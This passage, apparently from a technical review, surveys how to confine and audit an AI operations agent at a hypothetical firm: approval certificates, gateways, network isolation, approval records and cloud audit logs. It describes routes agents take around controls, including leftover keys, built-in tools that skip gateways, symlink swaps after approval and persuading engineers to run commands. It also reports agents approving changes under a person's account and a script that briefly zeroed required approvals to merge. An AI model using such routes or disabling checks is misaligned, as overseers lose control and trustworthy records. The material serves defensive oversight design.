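*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system built this way. The agent proposes a change, an admission service decides whether to allow it and signs a certificate, and a broker carries out the change. The agent has no standing credential, meaning a key or role that works at any time without new approval. In the paper's running example, an agent proposes opening port 443 to a range of addresses.

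Each certificate describes one change and contains a nonce, a value that works only once. When a request arrives, the broker computes

$$V = c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge c_8$$

and goes ahead only if all eight conditions are true:

- $c_1$, signature: the admission service's signature is valid.
- $c_2$, match: the request has the same identifier and nonce as the certificate, and its operation, target and details fit what the certificate allows.
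- $c_3$, time: the certificate is within its validity period.
- $c_4$, policy: the policy hasn't changed since approval.
- $c_5$, revocation: the certificate carries the current revocation number. Raising this number cancels every outstanding certificate.
- $c_6$, drift: the relevant part of the system hasn't changed by more than an agreed amount since approval.
- $c_7$, replay: no earlier request has used this nonce.
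- $c_8$, enforceable limits: something on the path can enforce every limit in the certificate.

The last condition covers limits that cloud permissions may be unable to enforce. AWS can restrict a credential to adding inbound rules to one firewall group, but it may be unable to restrict the port or address range. The broker sends the request through a proxy, which checks the port and address range against the certificate before forwarding it. If neither the cloud nor a proxy can enforce a limit, the broker refuses the change.

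Once all eight conditions hold, the broker marks the nonce as used, obtains a new credential for this operation and target, makes the change and records the outcome. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the credential lasts 60 seconds, while AWS's minimum is 15 minutes. Someone who stole an AWS credential in that time could use it only on the one firewall group. But the proxy enforces the limit on the port, so the thief might be able to open a different port unless another AWS rule prevented it.

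The broker is useful only if the platform rejects changes from everyone else. On AWS, He and Yu use organization-wide rules that deny high-risk changes unless they come from the broker or a session it created. They also cap the permissions of the agent's own roles to exclude production changes. On Kubernetes, only the broker's account may create, edit or delete protected resources, and a further check rejects any change without a valid certificate identifier.

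He and Yu tested nine kinds of fault with 1,000 cases each, and the broker blocked every unauthorized change. The cases included missing and malformed certificates, reused nonces, outdated policies, and requests that didn't match their certificates. In one scenario, the broker lost contact with the service that supplies the revocation number. The researchers simulated this and 50 broker crashes in a test program, but measured speed on live AWS services.

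All nine tests measured how the broker handles requests. None called the cloud directly to change the firewall, so the perfect score is evidence that the broker's checks work, but not that an agent can't avoid the broker.

The broker added a median of 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on AWS, which Calder would hardly notice. Its other drawbacks are more important. It refreshes its copy of the revocation number every five seconds, and in tests a cancelled certificate could still work for up to 5.2 seconds. In a simulated workload where any background edit counted as drift, even a new description on a firewall group, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests. And if the broker fails, the agent can't change anything, which could tempt an organization to keep a spare key that bypasses it.

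### Closing the other exits

Removing the agent's credentials doesn't help if the agent finds others, such as a key in an old script. An organization can also restrict what the agent's software can reach.

Tests reported in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) show why it is necessary to rule out other routes in advance. In two agent runtimes, the agent had access to an authorization gateway but kept its built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway.

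Kodathala offers three remedies, ranked from weakest to strongest. The first is a program that scans the configuration files of common runtimes and raises an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. The second puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and blocks the agent's access to the host machine's files. The third is a credential broker. The agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after it has authorized the call.

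Calder would want both the locked network and the credential broker, because they protect against different mistakes. If someone leaves a working key on the agent's disk, the broker can't help, but the locked network stops the agent from using the key on the cloud. If the network rules accidentally allow a connection to the cloud, an agent without a key still can't change the firewall. Only the locked network helps with an internal service that accepts commands from any machine without requiring a key.

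None of the 15 models' dangerous calls succeeded with the gateway's policy in place, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The experiment applied the policy to calls the models produced. It didn't measure whether the locked network would contain a model trying to avoid the gateway.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that approval features inside agent frameworks can fail even for actions visible to the framework. Five of the six frameworks tested can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the agent's work, so an action on a parallel branch could go ahead while the person was still deciding. With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs.

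Khan's solution, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve each tool's action before the tool takes it. A developer can enforce this by wrapping every tool in code that contacts the gate, but may forget one. Khan therefore tested two ways for Linux to enforce it. One gives the tools a private view of the network in which they can reach only the gate. The other uses eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the kernel, to inspect each attempt to connect or send data and block those to any address except the gate's.

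Khan ran five frameworks inside the private network. Approved actions still worked, and when a tool without a wrapper tried to connect to the outside, Linux reported that the network was unreachable. The eBPF rules blocked connections and standalone messages to other addresses over both IPv4 and IPv6. In a separate test with realistic customer-service tasks, the gate added about one millisecond per write.

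Network rules don't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on, or from communicating with that program through a local socket or shared memory. Khan's test tool succeeded with all three methods when unrestricted, but with none under a profile that blocks the relevant requests to the kernel.

These restrictions also make a forgotten wrapper easy to notice. If Calder relies on wrappers alone and a developer forgets one, the tool works normally and its changes go unchecked, so nobody has a reason to notice. If the network allows connections only through the gateway, the same tool fails the first time anyone uses it, and the developer has to fix it.

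*Kairos* confines the whole agent, rather than individual tools, in a small virtual machine whose only connections to the outside are for files, network traffic and messages to the user. It keeps file changes in a separate copy until the monitor releases them, and sends network traffic through a proxy that can read encrypted requests. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

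On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. This result depends on both confinement and the monitor's judgment. An attack can succeed because the monitor checks a harmful request and lets it through, so the 2.7% doesn't measure how often agents bypass the monitor.

Most agents also need to contact the company that runs their language model. Khan's frameworks followed scripted plans in the confinement tests, so they didn't need this connection. Kairos leaves the connection open and assumes that the model provider isn't working with an attacker. Calder would have to add the provider to the list of permitted destinations or send that traffic through the gateway too. If the provider also runs tools on its own servers, the agent could use them to make changes from there, where Calder's network rules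 don't apply.

Letting Calder's agent read cloud settings freely creates another complication, because requests to read the firewall and requests to change it can go to the same address. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, point out that checks in the kernel can't see what kind of web request is inside an encrypted connection. A rule that lets the agent contact the cloud directly to read settings would therefore let it send changes too. Calder could send all cloud requests, including reads, through the gateway, or rely on the cloud to reject changes attempted with the agent's read-only credential.

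### Do the proofs assume what they set out to show?

He and Yu prove that, under their assumptions, an untrusted agent can't change production systems without a valid certificate. They suppose the agent has made such a change and show that every explanation leads to a contradiction. The explanation that matters most to Calder is that the agent called the cloud directly. They rule it out by assuming that the agent has no standing credentials and that the cloud rejects changes from anyone outside the broker's path.

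Other proofs have the same structure. Khan proves that SoundGate enforces its rules if every action waits for the gate's permission. David and colleagues prove that an agent's actions will satisfy a policy even if its model is hostile, provided every relevant action passes through a monitor first. They checked the core of their proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of a company's cloud account.

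A skeptic could fairly say that these proofs assume the very thing Calder wants to show. If $R$ is the set of all routes by which the agent could change the firewall, and $G$ is the gateway, they establish that

$$\big(\forall r \in R:\ r \text{ passes through } G\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every change is checked}$$

The left-hand side is Calder's question, and no proof about the gateway's code can answer it.

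The proofs are still useful, because a gateway can fail even when every request goes through it. It might crash halfway through an approval, or receive a cancellation and an approval at the same moment. While testing SoundGate, Khan found a bug that could have released the same action twice. A formal check of the design revealed another bug that ordinary testing had missed.

The better reply to the skeptic is that Calder can now investigate the assumption. "No identity except the gateway's can change the firewall" is a statement about permissions, whereas "the agent will never go around the gateway" is a prediction about a language model's behavior. At any given moment, a cloud account has a finite number of identities, permissions and network rules, so an engineer can list them, inspect them and try to break them.

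For Calder, the list might look like this:

| Class of route | What to inspect | Test, run from the agent's environment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Its permissions and the organization-wide deny rules | Request a firewall change |
| Other accounts | Roles that the agent, or anything it controls, can take on | Request each role that can change the firewall |
| Stored keys | Files, settings and secret stores that the agent can read | Search for keys that can make changes |
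| Services that act for others | Who can start or edit deployment pipelines and restore jobs | Try to start each one |
| Network destinations | Outbound network rules | Connect to an address that isn't permitted |
| Local channels | Restrictions on shared files, sockets and memory | Try each channel |
| The rules themselves | Who can edit permissions, network rules and the gateway | Request an edit |

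Every request should fail, and the search for keys should find nothing. Calder can test the first row without the risk of opening a port, because the AWS command for adding a firewall rule has a dry-run option that only checks whether the caller has permission.

A request can fail because of a misspelled command rather than a blocked route, so each test needs a companion that should succeed, such as the same dry run from the gateway's account. Khan took a similar precaution when testing file restrictions. Before each run, a program confirmed that the kernel was enforcing them, so that a machine without the feature couldn't appear to pass.

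Inspecting the rows one at a time can miss routes that combine them. For example, the agent might be unable to change the firewall or take on a role that can, but still be able to edit a script that runs under such a role. Calder can look for these combinations much as PeX searched the kernel. It would draw a point for each account, key, script and service, and an arrow from one to another wherever the first can use, start or edit the second. It would then delete the gateway and follow the arrows from the agent. If they still lead to something that can change the firewall, there is a way around the gateway; otherwise, every route in the drawing passes through it.

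### Routes that the list can leave out

The drawing contains only the routes that somebody put there, which form a list $L$. Inspection can show that every route in $L$ passes through the gateway, but the theorem requires this of every route in $R$. The remaining risk is in $R \setminus L$, the routes that exist but aren't on the list. Son's recount found six unchecked paths in a system previously described as fully mediated, which suggests that this set is often not empty.

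Some omissions come from defining the change too narrowly. A cloud provider may offer several operations that expose a server to the internet, and only some of them add a firewall rule. If Calder denies the agent permission to add rules but overlooks the other operations, it repeats the kernel developers' mistake with the old system call. The list should start from the effect Calder wants to control and include every operation that can produce it. As with PeX, there may be no official list to check this one against.

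A permitted destination can also make changes of its own. Calder's agent may have good reason to update support tickets or suggest code edits. If some tickets trigger an automatic firewall update, permission to write those tickets is also permission to change the firewall. These connections are easy to miss when another company runs the ticket system, because Calder can't inspect that company's code or permissions. Like the indirect calls that PeX couldn't follow, each connection is most cautiously treated as a possible route until somebody has traced where it leads.

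The list also assumes that the platform enforces its restrictions correctly. He and Yu acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the cloud provider's permission system has a flaw, and *Kairos* excludes attacks that escape from its virtual machine. Calder can test whether the cloud refuses particular requests, but it has to trust the provider to refuse the ones it hasn't tested. Later changes could also open a new route, so Calder should repeat the inspection whenever permissions, network rules or connected services change. Emergency accounts need their own entry on the list because they are meant to work when the gateway fails.

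Finally, the agent may be able to get a person to make the change. If it writes a command in a chat window and an engineer pastes it into her own terminal, the command reaches the cloud from an authorized employee's account, so none of the restrictions on the agent apply. Calder has to state in its policy whether this counts as a change by the agent. If it does, the engineers' accounts belong on the list too.

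## Approval records that can be matched to a change

Suppose Calder has closed every route around its gateway, and in April an auditor asks which approval allowed the firewall rule that the agent added on 3 March. The answer depends on what the approval service stored at 14:05 that day, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing detail a month later.

### What the record has to contain

Wu and colleagues list what a system should fix in writing before it releases a risky action, including a hash of the exact action, the policy versions, a validity interval, the issuer and a number unique to that decision. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, gives a shorter version in a few lines of code. To match approvals with changes afterwards, Calder needs nine fields:

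| Field | Calder's entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The duty engineer's account | The approval could have come from someone with no authority to give it |
| Agent identity | The operations agent | Another of Calder's agents could use the approval |
| Operation | Add an inbound rule | An approval to remove the rule would look like an approval to add it |
| Target | The database servers' firewall group | The agent could open the port on the payroll servers |
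| Exact arguments, or their hash | Port 22, from 203.0.113.0/24 | The agent could let in the whole internet |
| Policy version | Firewall policy, version 7 | If version 8 requires two approvers, the auditor might fail a change that needed only one |
| Validity period | Issued 14:05, expires 18:05 | The agent could reopen the port on 20 March, long after the repair |
| Single-use number | A random value, used at 14:06 | The agent could close the port at 15:00 and reopen it at 17:30 on the same approval |
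| Correlation identifier | A value also stored in the gateway's log, beside the cloud's identifier for the new rule | If the engineer approved the same rule twice that afternoon, the auditor couldn't tell which approval the agent used |

Wu and colleagues point out that, to enforce single-use numbers, a system has to track whether each approval is still available and mark it as used in the same indivisible step as the change. They tested a small in-memory version by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 100 trials. Calder can't update its own database and Amazon's firewall in one indivisible step, so its gateway should mark the number as used before making the change. A crash between the two steps would then waste an approval, which is better than letting the agent use it twice.

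If the same address range is written in two different ways, the hashes differ, so the gateway has to put each request's arguments into a standard form before hashing them. But a careless standard form can give different requests the same hash. In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) examined a tool that signs authorization records for two coding agents. For one of them, OpenAI's Codex, the tool joined a command's arguments with spaces before hashing. A command to delete one file called "old rules" would then have the same hash as a command to delete two files called "old" and "rules". Calder should store the full arguments as well as the hash, so that an auditor can see what the engineer approved.

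A record can have a valid signature even if its contents contradict each other. Zhou made validly signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to, for example by recording a different decision. The verifier accepted five kinds of contradiction until Zhou added the missing comparisons.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites European rules that have for years required the code authorizing an online payment to be tied to the amount and the payee. If either changes, the code stops working. By contrast, none of the ten agent runtimes the paper examined produced an approval record that a third party could verify. In the paper's own design, the approver's phone signs a hash of the exact action, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This proves that the phone signed the hash, but not that its owner saw an accurate description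 of the action.

The approval service should also store requests that nobody approved. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a request that expires without a response counts as rejected, and its record names no individual. If Calder's service instead recorded that the duty engineer had rejected a request she never saw, the auditor would have a false record.

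### Binding an approval to an object

A record can contain all nine fields and still cover the wrong thing, because what a name refers to can change after the approval. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a system that handles this problem for coding agents. The agent runs in an isolated environment and sends every request through a broker outside it.

Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a link to `.env`, a file of passwords. The broker follows the link before asking for approval, so the reviewer sees a request to read `.env`. If the reviewer agrees, the broker ties the approval to the agent's environment, the tool, the exact parameters and the file, which it identifies by its file system number. The agent then sends the request again with the approval's identifier. The broker follows `config.txt` again and refuses the request if it leads to a different file.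 Each approval can be used only once and expires after ten minutes.

In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, a developer first stages edits and then commits them, which saves them as a new version. The approval to commit also covers the repository's state: the current version, the branch and the staged edits. It stops working if the agent stages something else.

Commey added these bindings after finding that an earlier version of the system was vulnerable because it tied approvals only to the request's parameters. An agent could get approval to read a harmless file through a link and then point the link at another file, or get approval to commit a typo fix and then stage other code before committing. When Commey removed the bindings from the finished system, two more of the 74 scripted attacks succeeded.

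Commey warns that the protection doesn't record everything that matters to a merge or a rebase, which combine or rewrite lines of work. A program outside the system, such as the developer's editor, could also change a file after the broker checks it but before the broker writes to it.

Calder's approval also refers to the database servers' firewall group by name, and a rule added to that group applies to every server in it. If someone puts a payroll server into the group just after the engineer approves, the rule will expose that server even though the rule's port, address range and group all match the approval. To prevent this, the approval service would store the group's permanent identifier and a list of its servers, and the gateway would fetch the list again before sending the command. Calder would also need to treat adding a server to the group as a consequential change, because someone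 could add one after the port was open.

### When the approved file draws on others

Many firms describe their firewalls in text files instead of sending commands one by one, and a tool such as Terraform makes the cloud match the description. Suppose Calder did this, and its engineer approved a short file containing the instruction to run Terraform. The approval service could store that file's hash and refuse to run the file if anyone edited it. But the port and address range are in other files that Terraform reads, and somebody could edit those after the approval without changing the approved file's hash.

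Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this happens in ordinary development. The study covered 20 public repositories, each with a file that someone might be asked to approve. For each repository, Hossen worked out the authority set, meaning the approved file and every other file in the repository that the run is configured to read and that affects its result. These sets ranged from 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5.

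Hossen then went through 5,251 commits in the repositories' histories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file untouched, so a check on that file alone would have missed them. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. The approved file was untouched in 145 of 184 commits where deployment files drew on separate settings and templates, but in only 1 of 24 where a program generated the other files. Hossen chose the repositories to show different kinds of file dependency, so the overall share is not an estimate for repositories in general.

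The remedy is a receipt that covers the whole set. Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the files' paths in alphabetical order, and let $R[p_i]$ be the contents of file $p_i$. The checker computes

$$d = H\big(p_1 \parallel H(R[p_1]) \parallel \cdots \parallel p_n \parallel H(R[p_n])\big)$$

with separators between the parts. It stores $d$ at approval and computes it again before the run. If anyone has edited, renamed or deleted a file in the set, the two values differ. Some tools read every file in a directory, so the receipt must cover the directory's full list of files too. Otherwise somebody could add a new file without changing $d$.

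In local copies of two repositories, Hossen edited files that the approved file relied on. One edit widened a permission and the other removed a requirement for human approval. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, but the receipt rejected them.

A simpler choice is to approve one saved version of the entire repository and run only that version. Hossen recommends this where possible. It doesn't suit a standing approval, such as permission to run a deployment command whenever necessary, because any later commit would end the approval, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. With a receipt over the authority set, someone would have to approve again after about one commit in ten.

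If $A$ is the true authority set and $S$ is the set in the receipt, the receipt is sound when $S \supseteq A$. It is exact when $S = A$, so that unrelated edits don't end the approval. Calculating the hash is easy, but somebody has to decide what belongs in $S$. In June 2026 Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to decide this for four tasks. They computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records, and 59 records covered every file they should have. For one Terraform deployment, though, 16 runs produced five different sets, and in two of those runs the agent left out all 42 Terraform files. Newer models might do better, but a checker that relies on any agent's list still lets the agent decide what its own approval covers.

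Hossen concludes that the checker should compute the hash itself and get the list of files from a source it can verify. That source could be a saved Terraform plan that includes the configuration it came from, or a reviewed list kept in the repository. The agent's list can serve as a suggestion. These measures don't cover things outside the repository, such as downloaded software packages or the current state of the cloud, which need their own controls.

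### Agents approving under a person's name

The approver field names an account, but someone other than its owner may have used it to approve the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps lenders analyze borrowers. Manji is its technical lead and works with two other engineers. The firm was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of a company's controls, and wanted to use its approval records as evidence.

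The study covers all 786 pull requests that the firm merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to a shared version. Manji combined records from GitHub, which hosts the code, with transcripts of agent sessions saved on Manji's own computer from 14 September onward. Explicit markers show that agents were involved in at least 229 of the pull requests. Agents were probably also involved in another 428, which were opened from Manji's account without a marker.

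From 3 October, GitHub enforced the firm's rule without interruption. Nobody could merge a change into the main version unless an account other than the author's had approved it and an automated test had passed. Manji checked this independently, using a program that looked for an approval of each merge's exact final revision and a passing test on that revision, both completed before the merge. All 263 merges into the main version from 3 October passed this check, excluding routine updates by a bot. Before the firm began working under the rule in late September, only 103 of 391 merges had met the same standard.

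The agents had no GitHub accounts, so Manji's agents used Manji's account. When another engineer proposed a change, an agent session reviewed it, checked that the tests had passed, and submitted an approval. GitHub recorded the approval as coming from Manji, the technical lead. From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests by people, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted every approval. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

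Of the 263 merges, 71 (27%) depended entirely on approvals that agents had submitted this way. In 57 of those, the change also showed signs of an agent's work, so agents may have both written and approved changes that a second person appeared to have checked. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 had reached production, the version that customers use. Manji expects an auditor to sample from production changes and to read these approvals as the technical lead's own.

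The records do not rule out that a human decided on those 71 merges. Under the decision rule of Zhao and colleagues, the records support the claim that a second account approved every merge, but the claim that a second person did is undecidable. If the firm's policy had required people to submit their approvals themselves, the transcripts would show 71 violations. The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from their computers. One engineer said that review agents read the code and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and made the decision.

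Two other incidents show why the remaining fields matter. On 14 October an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next pull request in line, so six approvals no longer referred to the version that the agent merged. This happened on working copies that the rule didn't cover, and an engineer approved the combined change before it entered the main version. Shortly after the study period, an engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", written in a comment. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and the gate only counts approvals, so both changes went in without the precondition being met.

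Manji's account could also change the approval rule. Before 3 October, an agent's script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the setting ten seconds later.

Manji's main remedy is to give agents their own identities and reserve approval for accounts that no agent can use. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The firm would also need to list the people whose approvals count and have GitHub require approval from one of them. Manji recommends that only people be able to change this rule, and that the record of each action show which agent session took it and on whose decision. Manji also recommends that each change be approved by someone other than the last person or agent to edit it. The program that checked the merges should run regularly.

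Three days after the study ended, the firm had not put the new identities or the approval list in place, so we don't know how well they would work there. The study also covers only one small firm, and its author ran the agents. For Calder, the study suggests that the engineer should approve changes from a device the agent can't reach, such as the phone in Kodathala and colleagues' design.

### Approving one action or many

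Even an engineer who makes every decision herself will want to make fewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of each action, a batch of related actions, or a whole plan.

Individual approvals are the easiest to match with changes, because each record should lead to one change. A batch can be almost as easy if it lists every action in full. If Calder's engineer approves twenty firewall rules at once, and each rule has its own arguments and single-use number, an auditor can find a rule that the agent never added or one that it added twice. If the record contains only the words "twenty firewall rules", the auditor can check the number of changes but not their contents. Approving a batch also commits the engineer to the twentieth rule before she sees the effect of the first. The record should therefore state what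 must still be true when each rule takes effect, and whether the agent should stop if one fails.

An approved plan such as "restore the contractor's access" is much harder to check, since an auditor would have to judge which changes it was meant to include. Kodathala and colleagues suggest letting an approval leave certain details open within stated limits, as long as it fixes all the others and sets a usage limit and an expiry time. Calder's engineer might allow port 22 for any single address in the contractor's range, up to five times before 18:05, and a program could check each of those limits.

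An approver who reviews each step individually can also miss that several harmless-looking steps add up to something they would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice records into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver cannot see the problem from the request.

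Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. A screen that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect reduced it to 24.2%, although the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. People also took longer with more information, typically 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the linked version. Exact arguments make an approval easier to match to a change, but people who saw them still approved many unsafe requests.

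Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that asking people for approval less often makes them more careful. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action allowed 40.3% of those seven. Others first wrote standing rules for when the assistant could act, had to ask, or must never act. They mostly chose "ask", then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it. But the group with standing rules also blocked less overreach overall. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause real fatigue, so the study doesn't show how people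 would behave after hundreds of prompts.

Evidence suggests that heavy use of approval prompts wears people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about how agents handle files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Even attentive reviewers may disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who rated 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

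Neither kind of approval record shows whether the approver understood the change. An engineer who approves twenty rules in three seconds can't have read them, but taking three minutes doesn't prove that she did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting other evidence, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, what the screen showed them, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends testing reviewers with deliberately flawed proposals. Calder could show its engineers a firewall request with the wrong address range, and block it at the gateway even if they approve it. This would measure how often they notice such mistakes, but it couldn't show what the engineer understood when she pressed Approve at 14:05.

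## Recording what happened from outside the agent

The approval record for 3 March shows what the engineer allowed. To learn whether the agent did anything else, Calder needs a list of the firewall changes that actually happened, and the agent's own log can never show that such a list is complete. Calder needs an independent record, one that neither the agent nor its harness can alter. It could come from five places:

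| Where | What it captures | Who can alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway | Each request, its arguments and the decision | The gateway's administrators | Changes that go around the gateway |
| The cloud provider's log | Requests to the cloud from any program | The provider, and the customer for its own copies | Types of event that nobody turned on, and anything outside that cloud |
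| The operating system | Programs started and files changed | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine | What happens on other machines |
| The database's change log | Changes to stored data from any program | The database's administrators | Reads, and often who was using a shared account |
| The receiving party | What arrived | The recipient | Anything sent elsewhere or lost on the way |

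The gateway's log is usually the most detailed. Aegis, a gateway described by Nian and colleagues, logs each tool call's name, full arguments, output and time, and the gateway's decision, with separate entries for calls that it blocked or held for approval. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Its log identifies the program that made each call, but not the whole chain of agents that may have delegated the work.

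The gateway's log shows what the gateway checked, but it can't show a change that the agent made with a leftover key. Calder should use another record to find out what changed.

The operating system can record every program that starts on the agent's machine. If the agent adds a firewall rule with Amazon's command-line tool, the port and address range are part of the command, so they can appear in the record. But if the agent runs a script that builds the request internally, the record may show only that the script ran. An agent with administrator rights on the machine could also switch the recording off.

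Many databases write each change to a log before applying it, so they can recover after a crash. That log covers changes from any program, including one that connects directly and skips the application's checks. But because the log is meant for recovery, it may not identify who made a change, and the database may delete entries it no longer needs.

Calder has the least influence over the receiving party's record. When one AWS customer uses another's encryption key, each gets its own log entry. The entries share an identifier, described in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, which lets an auditor match them. The recipient of an email likewise has a copy that the sender can't edit. But an auditor needs the recipient's cooperation, and can't know to ask a recipient who appears in none of Calder's records.

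### What Amazon's log leaves out

CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its cloud services, is the best place for Calder to look for firewall changes. It would show a rule that the agent had added with a leftover key. AWS classes changes to an account's resources, such as its network routing rules, as management events, which CloudTrail logs by default. Each entry gives the time, account, source address and details of the request. Entries for changes also include the service's response, which in Calder's case should contain the new rule's identifier. The gateway stored that identifier too. CloudTrail also logs failed requests, with an error code, so an auditor has to separate them from actual changes.

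Many other actions are data events, which CloudTrail logs only if the customer turns on that logging and pays for it. The list in AWS's *Logging data events* includes reading or deleting stored files, changing items in Amazon's DynamoDB database and sending text messages. Calder's agent could delete every shipping document from storage without leaving an entry in the default log.

Running a function, a small program stored in the cloud, is also a data event. If the agent runs a function that changes the firewall, the default log shows the firewall change under the function's identity. It doesn't show that the agent ran the function, so an auditor might attribute the change to routine automation.

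Amazon keeps management events for 90 days in a history that customers can't alter, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. The entry for 3 March would therefore disappear at the start of June. To keep entries longer, a customer creates a trail, which copies them to storage the customer controls. Each 90-day history covers only one of Amazon's geographic regions, and so does a trail created with the command-line tool's default settings. An auditor who checked only the region where Calder normally works would miss a server the agent had started in another.

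Entries typically reach a trail about five minutes after the request, but Amazon doesn't guarantee this. If the storage is unreachable, Amazon keeps trying to deliver entries for 30 days. CloudTrail can add a note to an entry if it arrived late, if it corrects an earlier one, or if an outage stopped a service from logging events, which Amazon describes as exceptionally rare. An auditor who compares March's records on 1 April should still repeat the comparison later and look for these notes. CloudTrail normally omits a request's details if they exceed 100 kilobytes, so a very large batch of changes could appear without its contents.

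A customer can stop or delete a trail, or filter particular requests out of it to save money. AWS notes that the 90-day history continues regardless. Setting up logging is itself a management event, so the history should show who changed the trail. A company with several Amazon accounts can create one trail for all of them from a central account, and the other accounts can't modify or delete it. Calder should run its agent in one of those other accounts and give the agent no access to the central one.

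### Kubernetes logs and missing contents

Kubernetes leaves more of these choices to its administrators. It logs no requests at all unless someone supplies a policy file, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. The file is a list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines how much Kubernetes records:

- nothing
- metadata, such as the account, time, operation and target
- metadata and the contents of the request
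- metadata, the request and the response

The default level in Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* is "None", so a request that matches no rule leaves no entry in the audit log. If a broad rule near the top records only metadata, a more detailed rule below it has no effect on the same requests.

Kubernetes can write the log to a file on its own server, where the administrator limits the age, number and size of old files. It can also send entries to another system, which protects the log better if someone takes over the server. By default, it sends these entries in batches, waiting up to 30 seconds, and drops entries if its 10,000-entry buffer is full. A flood of harmless requests could therefore cause it to drop the entry for a harmful one. Kubernetes publishes a count of entries lost to export errors, which an auditor should ask for.

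In its strictest logging mode, Kubernetes rejects a request if it fails to log the request's arrival. This nearly guarantees an entry for every change made through requests that the policy covers at that stage. However, a logging failure can stop the agent and everyone else from working, and the result of a request may still go unlogged.

According to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*, the preset audit policy in Google's managed version of Kubernetes generally records changes with the full request and response. It records only metadata for secrets, which hold items such as passwords, and config maps, which hold settings. If Calder kept its list of permitted address ranges in a config map and the agent edited the list, the log would show the agent's account, the time and the config map's name, but not which addresses the agent had added.

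### Action coverage and record fidelity

Nian and colleagues measure missing actions and missing details separately. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary details that the log holds for each action it includes.

Let $S$ be the set of relevant actions and $S_{\text{cov}}$ the set of those with at least one recorded detail. For an action $s$, let $N(s)$ be the details needed to reconstruct its effect and $F(s)$ the details in the log. Then

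$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S_{\text{cov}}|}{|S|} \qquad\qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|N(s) \cap F(s)|}{|N(s)|}$$

Suppose Calder's agent makes ten firewall changes, and reconstructing each one takes five details: the operation, firewall group, protocol, port and address range. Two logs of the same day could score very differently:

| What the log holds | Coverage | Fidelity |
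|---|---|---|
| All ten changes, but only the operation for each | 10/10 = 1.0 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Four of the changes, with all five details | 4/10 = 0.4 | 5/5 = 1.0 |

With the first log, Calder would know that the agent made ten changes but couldn't match any of them to an approval. With the second, it could check four changes but wouldn't know that the other six had happened.

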